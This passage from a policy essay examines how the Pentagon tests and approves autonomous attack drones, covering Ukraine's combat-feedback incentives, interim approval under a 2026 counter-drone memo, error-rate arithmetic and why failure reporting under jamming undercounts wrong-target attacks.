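The argument that combat is the best test is much stronger for missed targets than for attacks on the wrong target. Troops soon notice when jamming makes their drones miss, because the enemy is still there, and they have good reason to complain. An attack on the wrong target is harder to notice because the drone still hits something, the video may end before impact, and nobody can safely visit the site. Even the investigators who searched Kosovo after the war could not account for many of the strikes.

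The Pentagon has also lost some of its means of learning about civilian harm. In May 2026, its inspector general reported that the programme for reducing such harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. As things stand, combat could show the Pentagon which drones get through jamming, but it would be a poor way to learn which ones attack civilian vehicles such as tractors. That evidence has to come mainly from trials, where testers know what every target is.

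Ukraine is the usual example of learning through combat. Its units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on new equipment through a state-run marketplace. Since 2025, Brave1, the defence innovation body, has also invited foreign companies to send weapons for troops to test at the front, with the troops reporting back on the results. These arrangements get results to manufacturers quickly. But points for confirmed hits give units no reason to look for civilian vehicles that a drone attacked by mistake.

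A person still chooses or approves the target for most of Ukraine's drones, which makes up for some of the missing evidence about how the software behaves when its sensors are degraded. Another country that approved autonomous weapons as quickly as Ukraine approves piloted ones would lack this safeguard.

### Approval with conditions

The simplest compromise between full approval and none is to approve a weapon only for the conditions in which it has passed testing, and add others later. The Department of Defense already tells commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and certification. Project Agincourt could make such limited approvals easier, because its leaders expect commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of systems. A drone could go to the Pacific for use over open water while testers were still flying it in European woodland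 and artillery smoke.

Limited approval is weakest where troops cannot tell that they have crossed a limit, as with a new decoy or careful spoofing. Limits are also harder to follow in an emergency, because a unit under attack with only one kind of drone left will be tempted to launch it into smoke it was never tested in. Software could enforce limits on the conditions that the drone can measure. If commanders are allowed to override the software, a record of each override would at least show who accepted the risk and how often.

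Interim approval lets troops use a weapon before its testing is complete. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth applied this to systems that shoot down or disable drones. Officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They must treat delay itself as a risk and generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth later issued a new version of the guidance.

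The memo does not cover attack drones, but the same pressure for speed applies to them. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer who already has error rates for dust and jamming, but it is not enough time to produce them. The memo also requires a written reason for every refusal, and the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official with weak evidence either way would therefore find it easier to approve.

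Another of its rules bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This makes sense for a fuse, which works much the same in Arizona as in Norway. For recognition software, a move from desert to snow may itself be a material change, even if no component or line of code changes.

A time limit alone also does little to control the harm from an interim approval. If a drone makes 45 test attacks without hitting a wrong target, its error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, 2,000 attacks during a six-month interim approval would include about 100 on wrong targets. If troops had to stop after 40 attacks for a check of the results, the figure would be about two. Officials should therefore cap the number of attacks as well as the number of months, and start in places where a mistake is unlikely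 to kill a civilian.

Mandatory failure reporting, as in the Senate draft, could supply the evidence for widening or withdrawing an approval. The main difficulty is that the same jamming that causes a failure can block the radio link needed to report it. An attack drone's explosion destroys its onboard records, so the drone has to transmit them before impact.

Suppose troops make 400 attacks with a working link, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and 600 under jamming, of which 10 per cent are wrong. That makes 64 wrong attacks, a true error rate of 6.4 per cent. The repository receives records of all 400 attacks in the first group but only 30 in the second, 3 of them wrong. It then holds records of 7 wrong attacks, and dividing these by all 1,000 attacks gives an error rate of 0.7 per cent. To avoid this mistake, units would have to report every attack, the conditions at the time, and whether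 any record of the outcome survived. Analysts could then see that they know almost nothing about 570 of the attacks under jamming, and ask for trials in those conditions.

Troops also need a reason to report near misses. If combat performance decides which systems get funding, a unit that likes its drones, or a company that sells them, gains nothing by admitting one. Civil aviation in the United States faced a similar problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and in return the regulator limits the penalties for unintentional violations. The Pentagon could likewise keep its repository separate from the command that buys the drones.
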